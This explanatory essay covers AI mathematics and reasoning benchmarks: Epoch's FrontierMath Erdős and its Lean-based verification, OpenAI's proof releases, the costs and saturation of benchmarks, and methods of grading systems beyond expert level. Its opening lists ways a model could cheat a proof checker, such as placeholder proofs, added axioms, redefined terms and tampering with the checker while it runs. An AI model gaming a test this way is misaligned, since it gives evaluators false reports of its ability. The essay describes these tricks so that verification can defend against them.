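Running the submitted proof through Lean isn't enough, because a model could cheat. The submission could use "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. It could also add the conjecture as an axiom, or redefine one of the conjecture's terms to make it trivially true. It could also contain code that tampers with the result while Lean is reading the file.

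Epoch therefore uses Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, Comparator reads the submission in an isolated environment that the model can't reach. It requires the theorem, and every definition the theorem depends on, to be identical to the official copy. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms. It then runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each logical step, and ignores whatever the model's own copy of Lean reported.

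Users of the benchmark still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment. Epoch assumes that Lean contains bugs but expects them to let a false proof through only very rarely. A kernel bug would matter to everyone who uses Lean, so many people have reason to look for one. By contrast, each problem in Open Problems has its own verifier, and few outsiders can inspect these verifiers.

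The drawback of this reliability is that models must write their proofs in Lean as well as find them. OpenAI's proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it relied on a deep theorem that wasn't in Mathlib. A human author can cite such a theorem in one line, but a model taking this test has to prove it from scratch within the same $300 budget. Some of the failed attempts may therefore have contained a correct idea that the model couldn't write out in Lean within that budget. Epoch chose not to use Lean in Open Problems partly to avoid this problem.

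The test also gives no credit for partial results that mathematicians would value. If a model showed that one of the conjectures would imply a solution to a much more famous unsolved problem, specialists might consider that the best possible result on the conjecture for now, but the model would score zero.

### Two solutions out of 68, then five

Epoch tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, together with two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Fable 5 and Fable 5.1). Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%, and the other models resolved none.

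Scores of two and zero would normally be too close to separate two models, but Epoch's further attempts with Astra provide more evidence. Some of these used larger budgets or different software. Astra resolved its first conjecture in all six attempts and its second in all four, so neither success was a fluke. It also resolved three more conjectures at least once each. The table lists all five, with their numbers on Bloom's website.

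| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring networks that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside networks with many links | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
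| 571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is probably the oldest open problem Erdős posed. It concerns lists of whole numbers in which any two different selections have different sums. The list 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has this property, and with *n* numbers the largest is half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found other such lists in which the largest number is only about 22% of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the percentage could never fall below some fixed level above zero. Astra proved that it can be as small as you like if *n* is large enough.

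This result doesn't count towards Astra's score, although Astra found it during the official run. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch calculated its costs using the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. At Astra's actual prices, the disproof cost $405. With a limit of $500 per problem, the same run would have scored three out of 68.

Epoch's attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, including about $20,000 for Astra's official run. The 14 successful attempts account for about $4,600 of that. Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none of them. The average across all attempts was about $44,000 per solved problem, so counting only the successes would make it look far cheaper for Astra to solve famous problems, at a few hundred dollars each. Much of the total was spent looking for further solutions. At the official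 run's success rate, Epoch estimates an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solved problem.

According to the benchmark's results page, people or AI systems anywhere had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, and the count was the same on 23 November. The solutions will eventually enter models' training data, so Epoch plans to compare later models only on conjectures that were still open when those models' training data ended. The models it had tested by late October had no training data from after June, so they could not have learned a solution that way.

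### What an announcement leaves out

In a July 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, published as *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao argued that most evidence about AI's ability to do research mathematics did not come from controlled conditions. *FrontierMath Erdős* lists four shortcomings he identified.

Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what those cost. Readers can't tell how much the mathematicians who wrote the prompts helped the model, and often can't tell how much of a solution had already been published. The benchmark's makers add that nobody gives different models the same problems, so the announcements don't show which model is better or when the ability first appeared.

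In August 2026, for example, OpenAI presented ten results on long-standing problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and said each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Epoch's experience with Astra shows how much difference such failed attempts can make.

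In October, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model. The model had received about 4,000 problems, and the papers fell into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

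The table sets this release against Tao's four points and the fifth.

| Question | FrontierMath Erdős | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|---|
| How often did the model fail? | Every result is public | About 4,000 problems tried, with results on 372 |
| What did it cost? | At most $300 per attempt | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, on average |
| How much did people help? | No guidance, and the software is public | One prompt for most results, but only ten of the proofs come with their prompts |
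| Was the solution already published? | Nobody knew of a solution in August 2026, though the ideas may be old | The problems were open, though the ideas may be old |
| How do other models compare? | Five models under the same conditions | One model, which outsiders couldn't use |

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI considered about 234 of the 372 problems (63%) fully solved, or 6% of the 4,000 the model received. The model had settled special cases of another 27% of the 372. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

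The release also went well beyond what a test of concrete objects could have recorded. In his commentary from the summer of 2026, Romik expected AI's breakthroughs over the next year to be short proofs and mainly counterexamples or rare objects. Only 21% of OpenAI's October results were counterexamples. One of the others, a 199-page paper, proved that the zeta function has no zeros in an outer part of the region where they had not yet been ruled out. It was the first result of its kind, and it came with a Lean proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis itself on 20 November. Romik had used a proof of that hypothesis as his example of a result that Open Problems couldn't accept.

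OpenAI's release also solved many of Bloom's 68 conjectures. Astra's 3% in September measured one model, with one budget, that had to write everything in Lean, so it was a poor guide to how long the conjectures would stay open. Within two months, a quarter of the conjectures, which Bloom had chosen for their difficulty, were solved, compared with 6% of the problems OpenAI gave its model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the quarter includes everyone's efforts, but they suggest that Erdős's kind of problem suits AI unusually well.

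### What people still have to judge

People first have to decide which problems are worth solving, and AI now does part of this work. AI agents drew up HorizonMath's long list, and Leech and colleagues describe a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems, 90 of which OpenAI's October release appeared to solve. But Bloom, Litt and Romik disagree about which problems matter. Litt admits that he doesn't care for some of the problems in Open Problems and accepted them on the word of specialists. He has also written that in his own research, finding the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it, and none of these tests measures the ability to find one.

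Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because Lean only checks that a proof establishes the statement as written. Small details can change the meaning. For example, when Lean works with natural numbers, it treats 3 − 5 and any number divided by zero as 0. If the person writing a statement overlooks such a rule, a hard conjecture can become false or easy to prove, and a model that searches for any proof is likely to find the easy one.

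Sometimes the original problem is vague. Earlier in 2026, a different AI system worked through 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. One depended on the word "density", which has several meanings in number theory. The system disproved the statement for one meaning and proved it for another, and a third version is still open. When a problem on Bloom's own list was vague, he chose the version that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest.

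An error in a formal statement does the same kind of damage as an error in an answer key, but it is much easier to check for. A reviewer can ignore the proof, however long, and read only the statement. OpenAI's theorem about the zeta function takes nine lines to state and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so there is little room for a mistake. The reviewer still needs to know both Lean and the mathematics. Epoch AI said its staff were not Lean experts, the 18 new statements might contain errors, and it was looking for specialists to check them. Four days after OpenAI's October release, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

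The last judgment is whether a proof contains a new idea. No program can detect this. Mathematicians can take a long time to decide, because a proof that looks original may turn out to use a known method from another field. Until the summer of 2026, Epoch AI thought that even AI's most impressive results had come from known techniques, and it hoped Open Problems would show when that changed.

Bloom's early comments on Astra's five solutions show how varied the answers can be. Its proof of problem 548, which had been open since 1962, is short and elegant, and counts the same thing in two ways. Its four successful attempts at problem 126 produced three different arguments, all elementary, and the strongest proved far more than Erdős had asked for. Its two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. While trying to understand that argument, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, which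 are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and found this more natural. He considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five. It has been verified in Lean, but he expects mathematicians to take some time to work out how it relates to their many earlier partial results.

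## What these tests cost and how long they last

Epoch AI's attempts at the 68 Erdős conjectures cost more than it had cost to write and check all of GPQA three years earlier. Pessimists about AI testing think good tests now cost too much for the short time they stay useful. The table compares the main cases. A cell is empty where no figure has been published, or where leading systems aren't known to be near the ceiling.

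| Test | Year | Who wrote the questions | Payment or prizes | Highest published error rate | Early top score | Latest top score | Time to near the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | Specialists with or pursuing PhDs | About $120,000 for the full collection | 26% | 39% | 96% | About 2 years |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 2024 | More than 60 mathematicians | $300 to $1,000 per question | 43% | 2% | 87% | About 15 months |
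| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | Nearly 1,000 people, mostly academics | $500,000 in prizes | 29% (biology and chemistry) | 8% | 74% (with tools) | About 22 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 2025 | Research mathematicians | $7,500 per problem | 38% | 13% | 98% | At most 16 months |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 2025 | 57 virologists | | | 44% | 59% | |
| GDPval | 2025 | Professionals averaging 14 years' experience | | | 48% | About 99% (AI judges) | About 8 months (AI judges) |
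| First Proof | 2026 | Research mathematicians | | | 6 of 9 | 9 of 10 | 8 months |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 2026 | Paul Erdős, selected by Thomas Bloom | | | 3% | | |

The highest published error rate isn't always the most credible. GPQA's 26%, for example, is hard to reconcile with its scores. The times in the last column are also rough. GPQA's two years is an estimate by Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI. The figure for Humanity's Last Exam assumes that about a quarter of its answer keys are wrong, and the figure for Tiers 1–3 is based on the low ceiling of the uncorrected version.

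Newer tests seem to run out faster, but the table can't establish that, because it doesn't yet show how long all of them will last. A test from 2026 can have an entry in the last column only if it ran out within months, while the ones that will last for years still have empty cells.

### Writing a question that models fail

GPQA cost about $270 per question, including pay for the writer and the checkers. Prizes for Humanity's Last Exam averaged $200 across all published questions, but only 550 questions could win one, so most contributors worked for co-authorship or nothing. FrontierMath paid up to $1,000 for an ordinary problem and $7,500 for one in Tier 4. The price of a question rose nearly thirtyfold from GPQA to Tier 4, in about two years.

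The total cost of a test rose much less than the cost per question, because test makers bought fewer questions. Fifty problems at $7,500 each come to $375,000, which is less than the prize fund for Humanity's Last Exam. But having fewer questions makes scores less precise. A score of 50% has a standard error of 3.6 points on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions and 7.1 points on a 50-question test.

The time needed to write each question also went up. A GPQA question took about two hours of paid work. At the Berkeley meeting for Tier 4, thirty mathematicians spent a weekend finding ten problems that o4-mini couldn't solve, which is about six person-days per problem. Some of this increase comes from the move to research mathematics, where problems take longer to write whether or not a model has to fail them.

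Model filtering adds work for contributors, and the amount grows as models improve. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam made 70,000 attempts to get 13,000 questions past the models, so roughly one attempt in five succeeded. If better models failed only one question in fifty, a contributor would need about fifty attempts for each success. Burnham recalls that it used to be "too easy" to make a benchmark on which models scored zero.

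The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that developers' method for raising scores, though expensive, is much clearer than any method for creating meaningful tests at the frontier. Money may therefore not be the main obstacle to creating such tests.

### Checking, grading and running

Most of the evidence on checking questions is about how long it takes. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam were supposed to spend three to five minutes on a question, while solving a typical FrontierMath problem from scratch takes a specialist hours or days. No published accounts show what the later audits of either test cost. Checking may be getting faster, since Epoch released a corrected FrontierMath about a month after announcing that an AI-assisted review had found errors.

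Grading costs almost nothing when a program compares an answer with a key, but it is expensive when people have to judge the work. GDPval's graders needed 109 minutes for a first comparison, and each submission to First Proof's June round took about a day and a half of refereeing. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects from a freelancing site, and people judge whether the client would probably have accepted the AI's version. Burnham says the index's makers published little about what they paid the graders.

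Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who builds benchmarks at Epoch, says human grading would once have been "ludicrous" because tests had a thousand or more questions. It makes more sense when a test has only a few large tasks. In one experiment, Anthropic had Claude write a C compiler, a program that translates code in the C language into instructions a computer can run. Such an experiment can use tens of thousands of dollars of computing and produce a single program, so paying an engineer to examine the result adds relatively little to the cost.

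Of the four costs, running costs are the best documented. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine tests, or less than $2 per run. But one pass through GAIA, a test for AI assistants, can cost $2,829 with a leading model, before any discount for text the model has already processed. Another project found that costs on identical tasks varied by a factor of 33 depending on the software around the model.

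The clearest evidence of a rise in cost comes from Artificial Analysis, because it ran the same models before and after changing the tests in its Intelligence Index. In September 2026, the average cost per task was $7.63 for Claude Fable 5.1 and $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra. On the new version in late October, the averages were $13.04 and $6.24, up 71% and 91% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new mix of tests probably caused most of the increase.

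A tester can spend much less by accepting a lower score. On the October index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting, for $0.98 per task, and 58 at its highest, for $10.04. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for $1.27, about an eighth of the cost of Opus 5.5 at its highest setting.

Other claims about rising costs aren't backed by published accounts. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), tests of hacking ability are becoming too expensive to build because larger ones use more computing. This is plausible, but Axios gives no figure. The host of Epoch's podcast, putting the pessimists' case, said benchmarks now cost "millions of dollars". Adamczewski guessed that OpenAI had spent that much on GDPval, but OpenAI hasn't published a total.

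Some tests are too expensive to run at realistic scale. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives the example of testing whether AI can do AI research. The most important experiments use large numbers of processors inside AI companies, and providing that many would be expensive or impractical for an outside tester.

### A study of sixty benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for features that long-lasting tests share. They chose 60 text-only benchmarks, including GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, mostly from developers' own reports. They define saturation in the usual way, but call a benchmark stagnated if its top scores are indistinguishable and still well below the highest achievable score.

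Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in their scores. For a score *s* on a test of *n* questions, they calculate a standard error of

SE(*s*) = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/√*n*).

This is larger than the usual standard error because it divides by √*n* instead of *n*. They made the change because some of the benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, which would otherwise make even tiny gaps look meaningful. If *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, the index is

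*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √(SE(*s*₁)² + SE(*s*₅)²).

An index of 1 means the five models are tied, and one near 0 means they are far apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues call high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of 0.9 or more, which they call very high.

The count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on the choice of √*n*. In the study's data, the best and fifth-best scores on GPQA Diamond were 87.7% and 82.9%. With 198 questions, these scores give a high index of 0.88, but dividing by *n*, as is usual, gives a low one of 0.16. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the usual formula on all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category, out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, so the study is better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

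The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, had an index of 0.99 even though its top scores were only about 79%. GPQA Diamond already counted as highly saturated in this data, but its best score later rose by almost nine points. Humanity's Last Exam had an index of 0.22 at the time.

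Among benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% had a high saturation index, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. This difference wasn't statistically significant by itself. In a statistical model that considered many features together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent associations with saturation.

The association between saturation and test size is partly built into the index's formula. If GPQA Diamond had 2,000 questions and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.88 to 0.66 and it would no longer count as highly saturated. Larger tests do separate models better, for basic statistical reasons, but the 60 benchmarks are not independent evidence of this.

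### Expert writers and hidden questions

Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues cite the puzzle test ARC-AGI as one that lasted. They say in their summary that expert curation affects resilience, but in the body of the paper they say only that it "may improve" resilience. Experts tend to write harder questions, and the difficulty may matter more than who wrote them. The crowdsourced benchmarks were also older on average than the expert-curated ones.

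Keeping test data private made no measurable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect even a large benefit. If privacy had no effect, and each private benchmark had the same 48% chance of being highly saturated as the rest, all four would still avoid high saturation about 7% of the time. So even if none of the four had been highly saturated, that would have been weak evidence that privacy helps.

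The study does provide evidence against the idea that secrecy alone makes a benchmark last, as does FrontierMath, which became saturated even though most of its problems were private. Secrecy may still be useful because it makes cheating harder, so a high score on a private test is better evidence of ability, even if models reach it just as soon.

An observational study cannot show how long GPQA would have lasted if other people had written it or if its questions had been secret. This study also took a snapshot of benchmarks of different ages, mostly with scores from 2025, instead of following each benchmark until it saturated. Its record of known faults depends on how closely people had checked each benchmark. For example, it lists no issues for GPQA Diamond, although Epoch estimated that about 8% of the questions might be invalid.

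The makers of a new test could answer the question about secrecy by publishing a random half of its questions and comparing models' scores on the two halves over several years. Epoch did something similar on a small scale when it compared the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI has with those it doesn't have.

### Burnham's recipe

Burnham argues in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) that the familiar way of making reasoning tests is obsolete. Such tests use only text, have answers that are easy to grade, and set problems that human experts can solve within several hours but AI can't. He recommends giving up at least one of these features and accepts that the resulting tests will take more time and money.

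The cheapest option may be to use questions that aren't text-only. Burnham's team laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual, and asked at which step each part was first used. The best models scored about 40%. The team had no proper human baseline, but its informal trials suggested a person could do the task in well under half an hour. Burnham thinks one person can still make an interesting test of this kind in a week.

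Longer tasks are another option, though models have been catching up there too. In Adamczewski's MirrorCode, a model has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation. It can run the original program but can't see the code. The tasks range from small utilities to programs of about 100,000 lines. Adamczewski expected the test to be very hard, but models solved many of the early tasks before he released it. One task they completed was rebuilding a 16,000-line program, which he guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. By August, Epoch was describing this time-horizon measure as saturated too.

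Burnham suggests that people who already judge hard-to-grade work could also judge AI submissions. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, official judges marked AI solutions by the same rules as the students' solutions. A model could similarly submit a paper to a conference or a story to a competition. The judging process already exists, so no one has to invent one, but the extra entries still take up judges' time. Burnham acknowledges that some academic fields are already short of referees and suggests that AI companies could pay for the work.

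The last option is to set tasks beyond human experts, such as the unsolved problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems. Burnham also includes tasks with no natural top score, such as making a program run faster. A model can beat the human baseline on these tasks and still have room to improve. But as programs approach the fastest possible speed, differences between models could become too small to measure, and that speed may be unknown.

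First Proof gave up easy grading, but the best system still solved nine of ten problems within eight months of the first round. Each change Burnham recommends allows a harder test, but models can come to solve that test too. Trick questions aren't an easy solution either. Burnham reports that simple questions that fool the best models are getting harder to find, and models have come close to the average human score on SimpleBench, a test made of such questions.

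### The case against pessimism

On the podcast, Burnham and Adamczewski answered the argument that tests now cost too much for the year or two they last. Adamczewski agreed that costs are rising but expects the results to become more valuable too, because knowing what a system can do matters more when the system is powerful. If only one test still worked, it would be extremely valuable. Burnham suggested comparing spending on tests with AI companies' revenue, which has grown enormously.

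The sums look affordable for the industry by that comparison, but independent testers don't have that revenue. Taking the industry's money can make them somewhat less independent, as it did with Epoch when OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath.

Burnham also argued that a test can be useful even if models pass it on release day, because the result replaces a vague impression of progress with a measurement. The first result does have that value, but a test that every leading model passes can't track later progress. To avoid spending six months on such a test, he recommended trying a few sample tasks on current models first and releasing a small version early.

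AI can also help build the tests. When pressed, Adamczewski guessed that it doubled his speed, though he noted that people are bad at estimating this. The benefit could be large when a test has a short life. Suppose models will be able to pass a test nine months after work on it begins. If the test takes six months to build, it will be useful for three months, or for six if AI halves the building time.

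But AI speeds up some parts of the work more than others. Burnham said the bottleneck for Open Problems was finding suitable problems, and that AI's suggestions hadn't impressed him. HorizonMath had more success using AI agents to find candidates. Burnham guessed it would be six months to three years before someone could simply ask AI for a benchmark in a given field and get a good one.

Both men build benchmarks for a living, so they have a stake in the answer. Their historical argument is still fair. Existing tests also became too easy when GPT-4 and then reasoning models appeared, and each time people found harder ones.

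### Ten months in one index

Artificial Analysis's version history for its Intelligence Index shows how tests are replaced in practice. In January 2026 the index dropped three tests, including AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems added only five months earlier. That left ten tests. By the end of October, the index had dropped six of those, including GPQA Diamond and GDPval-AA, and replaced the other four with harder or corrected versions.

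Some replacements were also short-lived. In June, Artificial Analysis replaced a test in which models act as customer-service agents for a telecoms company with a similar one about banking because, it said, the newer test was better at separating leading models. The banking test lasted until September. That month Artificial Analysis released two new versions of the index. It said it had held back earlier changes to keep the index stable.

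CritPt, a test of research-level physics, went from very hard to partly solved within the year. In January the best score was 11.6%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. By October, seven leading models each solved the same 30 of the 70 questions in a revised version on every attempt. Artificial Analysis removed those 30 from its index and kept the other 40, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 72%. If Astra also solves the 30 removed questions, its score on all 70 would be 84%.

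Dropping the easy questions gives the index more room to separate models, but, like model filtering, it tends to raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If two of the 70 questions had wrong keys and both were among the 40 kept, the share would rise from 3% to 5%. CritPt's questions had been revised, which should help, and in November Artificial Analysis adopted CritPt's grading improvements and regraded every model.

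The type of test also changed. Tasks that a model carries out with software, such as fixing code or completing office projects, make up 60% of the October index. HLE-Diamond, the closest thing left to a traditional expert-written exam, counts for 10%. The share of the index that uses private questions or answers rose from 20% in the summer to 60%, a change meant mainly to stop developers from tuning their models to the tests.

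Frequent replacement makes scores hard to compare over time. On the September version, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) was three points behind the leader. On the October version, the gap was 12 points, counting as open-weight a Chinese model whose weights were due for release. New models may explain some of the difference, but changing the tests can change the measured gap even if no model improves. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index that tracks models on one continuous scale.

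## Whether a test can certify ability beyond its authors'

Artificial Analysis could replace the tests that models had mastered because people could still write harder ones. A sceptic can argue that this stops working once AI systems know more than anyone available to write the questions:

1. An answer key contains what its authors believe.
2. Where the authors are right, a system that knows more than they do gets the mark, but so does a system that knows exactly as much.
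3. Where the authors are wrong, the system that knows more gives the right answer and loses the mark.
4. The more knowledgeable system therefore scores no higher than one that shares all the authors' beliefs, and often lower.
5. So no score can show that a system knows more than the authors.

An imperfect answer key can even reverse a ranking of models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved this for questions with two options in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose the key is right on 84% of the questions, and every model also gets all of those right. The models then make mistakes only where the key is also wrong. Because there are only two options, their wrong answers match the key's and are scored as correct. A model with a true accuracy of 90% therefore scores 94%, one with a true accuracy of 95% scores 89%, and a perfect model scores 84%.

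The effect is weaker with more answer options, because two wrong answers needn't match. Dorner and colleagues also tried a realistic case with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They used the answers of Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta, as the answer key, and 79% of those answers were right. The resulting ranking of the ten best models was badly scrambled, though not reversed.

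A test can't certify knowledge beyond what its authors have collectively, but it can show that a model outperforms them individually. The author of a question may have spent weeks on it, and may have chosen it because they knew the subject better than anyone else. On GPQA Diamond, specialists answering other people's questions scored about 70%, and the best models now score 96%. This is good evidence that the models answer such questions better than a typical author would, but not that they know anything none of the authors knew.

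A test can provide evidence of ability beyond its authors' only if its correct answers come from somewhere other than the authors' own knowledge. There are several ways to find such answers, and a pass means something different with each.

### Pooling specialists

The mildest change is to use many authors. Nobody could have written Humanity's Last Exam alone, and nobody could pass it alone.

A pass on a test written by specialists in different fields certifies breadth. Suppose an exam covers ten fields equally, and each specialist scores 90% in their own field and 30% in each of the other nine, for 36% overall. A model that scores 80% in every field beats each specialist by 44 points overall but scores below the specialist in each field. Whether that counts as ability beyond the authors' depends on the job. A hospital deciding which department should see a patient might prefer the model,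 while a surgeon with one hard case might prefer a specialist.

Specialists can also be pooled on a single question that none of them can answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) develops ways to estimate a model's accuracy from the weak signals experts can give about tasks outside their competence. In a simplified medical example, every illness belongs to one of ten specialties, and a hospital shows each case to one specialist picked at random. Usually the specialist can say only that the illness isn't one of theirs. If the model has named the wrong specialty in such a case, there is a one in nine chance that it named this specialist's. So if specialists rule out the model's answer in 2% of these cases, the model is wrong in about 18% of them.

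Nobody had to diagnose a patient to get that figure, but the hospital needs about eleven times as many cases to match the precision it would get from full diagnoses. The method also relies on specialists never wrongly ruling out an illness in their own field, so it is still limited by people's combined knowledge.

### Starting from the answer

A question writer can start with the answer and work backwards to a question. For example, the writer multiplies the primes 83 and 97 to get 8,051 and asks for the two prime factors. The writer does one multiplication, while a solver who divides 8,051 by each prime in turn, starting from 2, needs 23 divisions. If the primes have 300 digits each, a computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but factoring the product by standard methods would take far longer than a human lifetime.

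If a test writer multiplies two primes and asks for the factors of the product, the answer key is correct as long as the multiplication is. The writer doesn't need to be good at factoring, so a pass can certify that the solver did something the writer couldn't. Hacking tests that hide a piece of text in a vulnerable system work in much the same way, as would a test in which someone plants a bug in a working program and asks a model to find it.

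A question may be easier than its writer thinks. Factoring 8,051, for example, takes 23 steps if the solver tries each prime in turn. But 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Because these factors are close together, a solver who knows Fermat's method of looking for a difference of squares needs only one step. A pass then shows only that the solver knew the method. Test makers need to know such shortcuts, or at least check that strong solvers aren't using one.

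The method also works only where it is easy to build a problem from a known answer but hard to recover the answer from the problem. Such problems are common in mathematics and computing, but a historian can't choose the cause of a war in advance and build a question around it.

### Checking a solution, or an objection to it

Some tests use unsolved problems, so nobody knows the answers when the test begins. A pass certifies that the submitted solution is right, even if no human could have found it. A failure certifies much less, because some of the problems may have no solution that a checking program could accept.

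Most arguments aren't written in a form a program can check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes a method for questions where people can no longer verify a whole answer. Models write questions for one another and must be able to answer their own. Other models then look for specific faults in an answer, and people judge only whether an alleged fault is real. Judging one fault is a much smaller task than verifying the whole answer, as it was with the lost minus signs in FrontierMath.

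A pass under this method means nobody found a fault they could demonstrate. Its value depends on the critics. If they learned the same false claim from the same popular source as the model that answered, the wrong answer will pass. The paper itself mentions another risk, that rewarding models for writing questions that defeat other models could teach them skills that carry over to other settings.

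### Waiting for the outcome

Sometimes the answer to a test question comes from later events. A person who can't predict next year's inflation can still grade everyone's predictions once the official figure comes out. Laboratory experiments can check a chemist's prediction in the same way, usually sooner.

One outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If a model gives a candidate a 70% chance and the candidate loses, the forecast may still have been good. Testers therefore score many forecasts. A common method is to square the difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and average the results, so a lower score is better.

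Suppose each event in a set has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. Their expected scores are 0.21 and 0.22. Chance variation in the outcomes can hide a gap that small, so it takes about 320 independent events for the expected gap to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the events are elections or recessions, collecting that many could take decades, longer than the model will be in use.

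Within those limits, good forecasts demonstrate an ability that no answer key written in advance could certify, because no author knew the answers. The result applies only to the kind of event in the test, and only if the forecast doesn't change what happens. For example, a widely believed prediction that a bank will fail may cause the failure.

### Beating an opponent

Chess is a clear example of how a test can measure ability beyond that of the people who run it. The rules determine who has won, and a beginner can recognise checkmate, so the judge doesn't need to be as good as the players. A program that regularly beats the world champion is therefore stronger at chess than every human, including the people who wrote it and the people who test it.

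But the result certifies the whole game, not the individual moves, as Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays far better than any person. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could now force checkmate.

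A record of wins also depends on the opponents. Researchers have beaten superhuman Go programs with simple strategies designed against them, even though those programs had beaten everyone who played normally. And unlike games, few kinds of work have a rule that determines the winner. When GDPval compares a model's report with a professional's, a person has to decide which is better, so the result depends on that person's judgment.

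### Consistency checks

Fluri and colleagues found Leela's mistake without being better than Leela at chess. They used a consistency check, which compares a model's answers to related questions instead of comparing one answer with a key. The tester needs to know only how the right answers must be related. For example, nobody knows how likely a team is to win the next World Cup, but the team can't be less likely to get through the group stage than to win the tournament. If a model's probabilities break this rule, at least one of them is wrong, but the check doesn't reveal which.

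Rotating or mirroring a chess position without pawns or castling does not change who should win. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions and had Leela evaluate rotated and mirrored copies on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In 0.09% of cases, or about 180 positions, two evaluations differed by more than 0.5, so at least one of them must have been wrong by more than 0.25. A targeted search found up to nine times as many of these failures as random sampling. Running Leela eight times as long reduced the number of failures, but only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

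They then tested forecasts by two OpenAI models of the time. The table shows how often each model's answers broke a rule by more than 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals never fall over time, and record times never rise | 42.0% | 16.0% |
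| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Both models are now old, and the improvement from one to the other suggests that today's models would do better. The checks would still be useful, because people can make them harder without knowing the answers.

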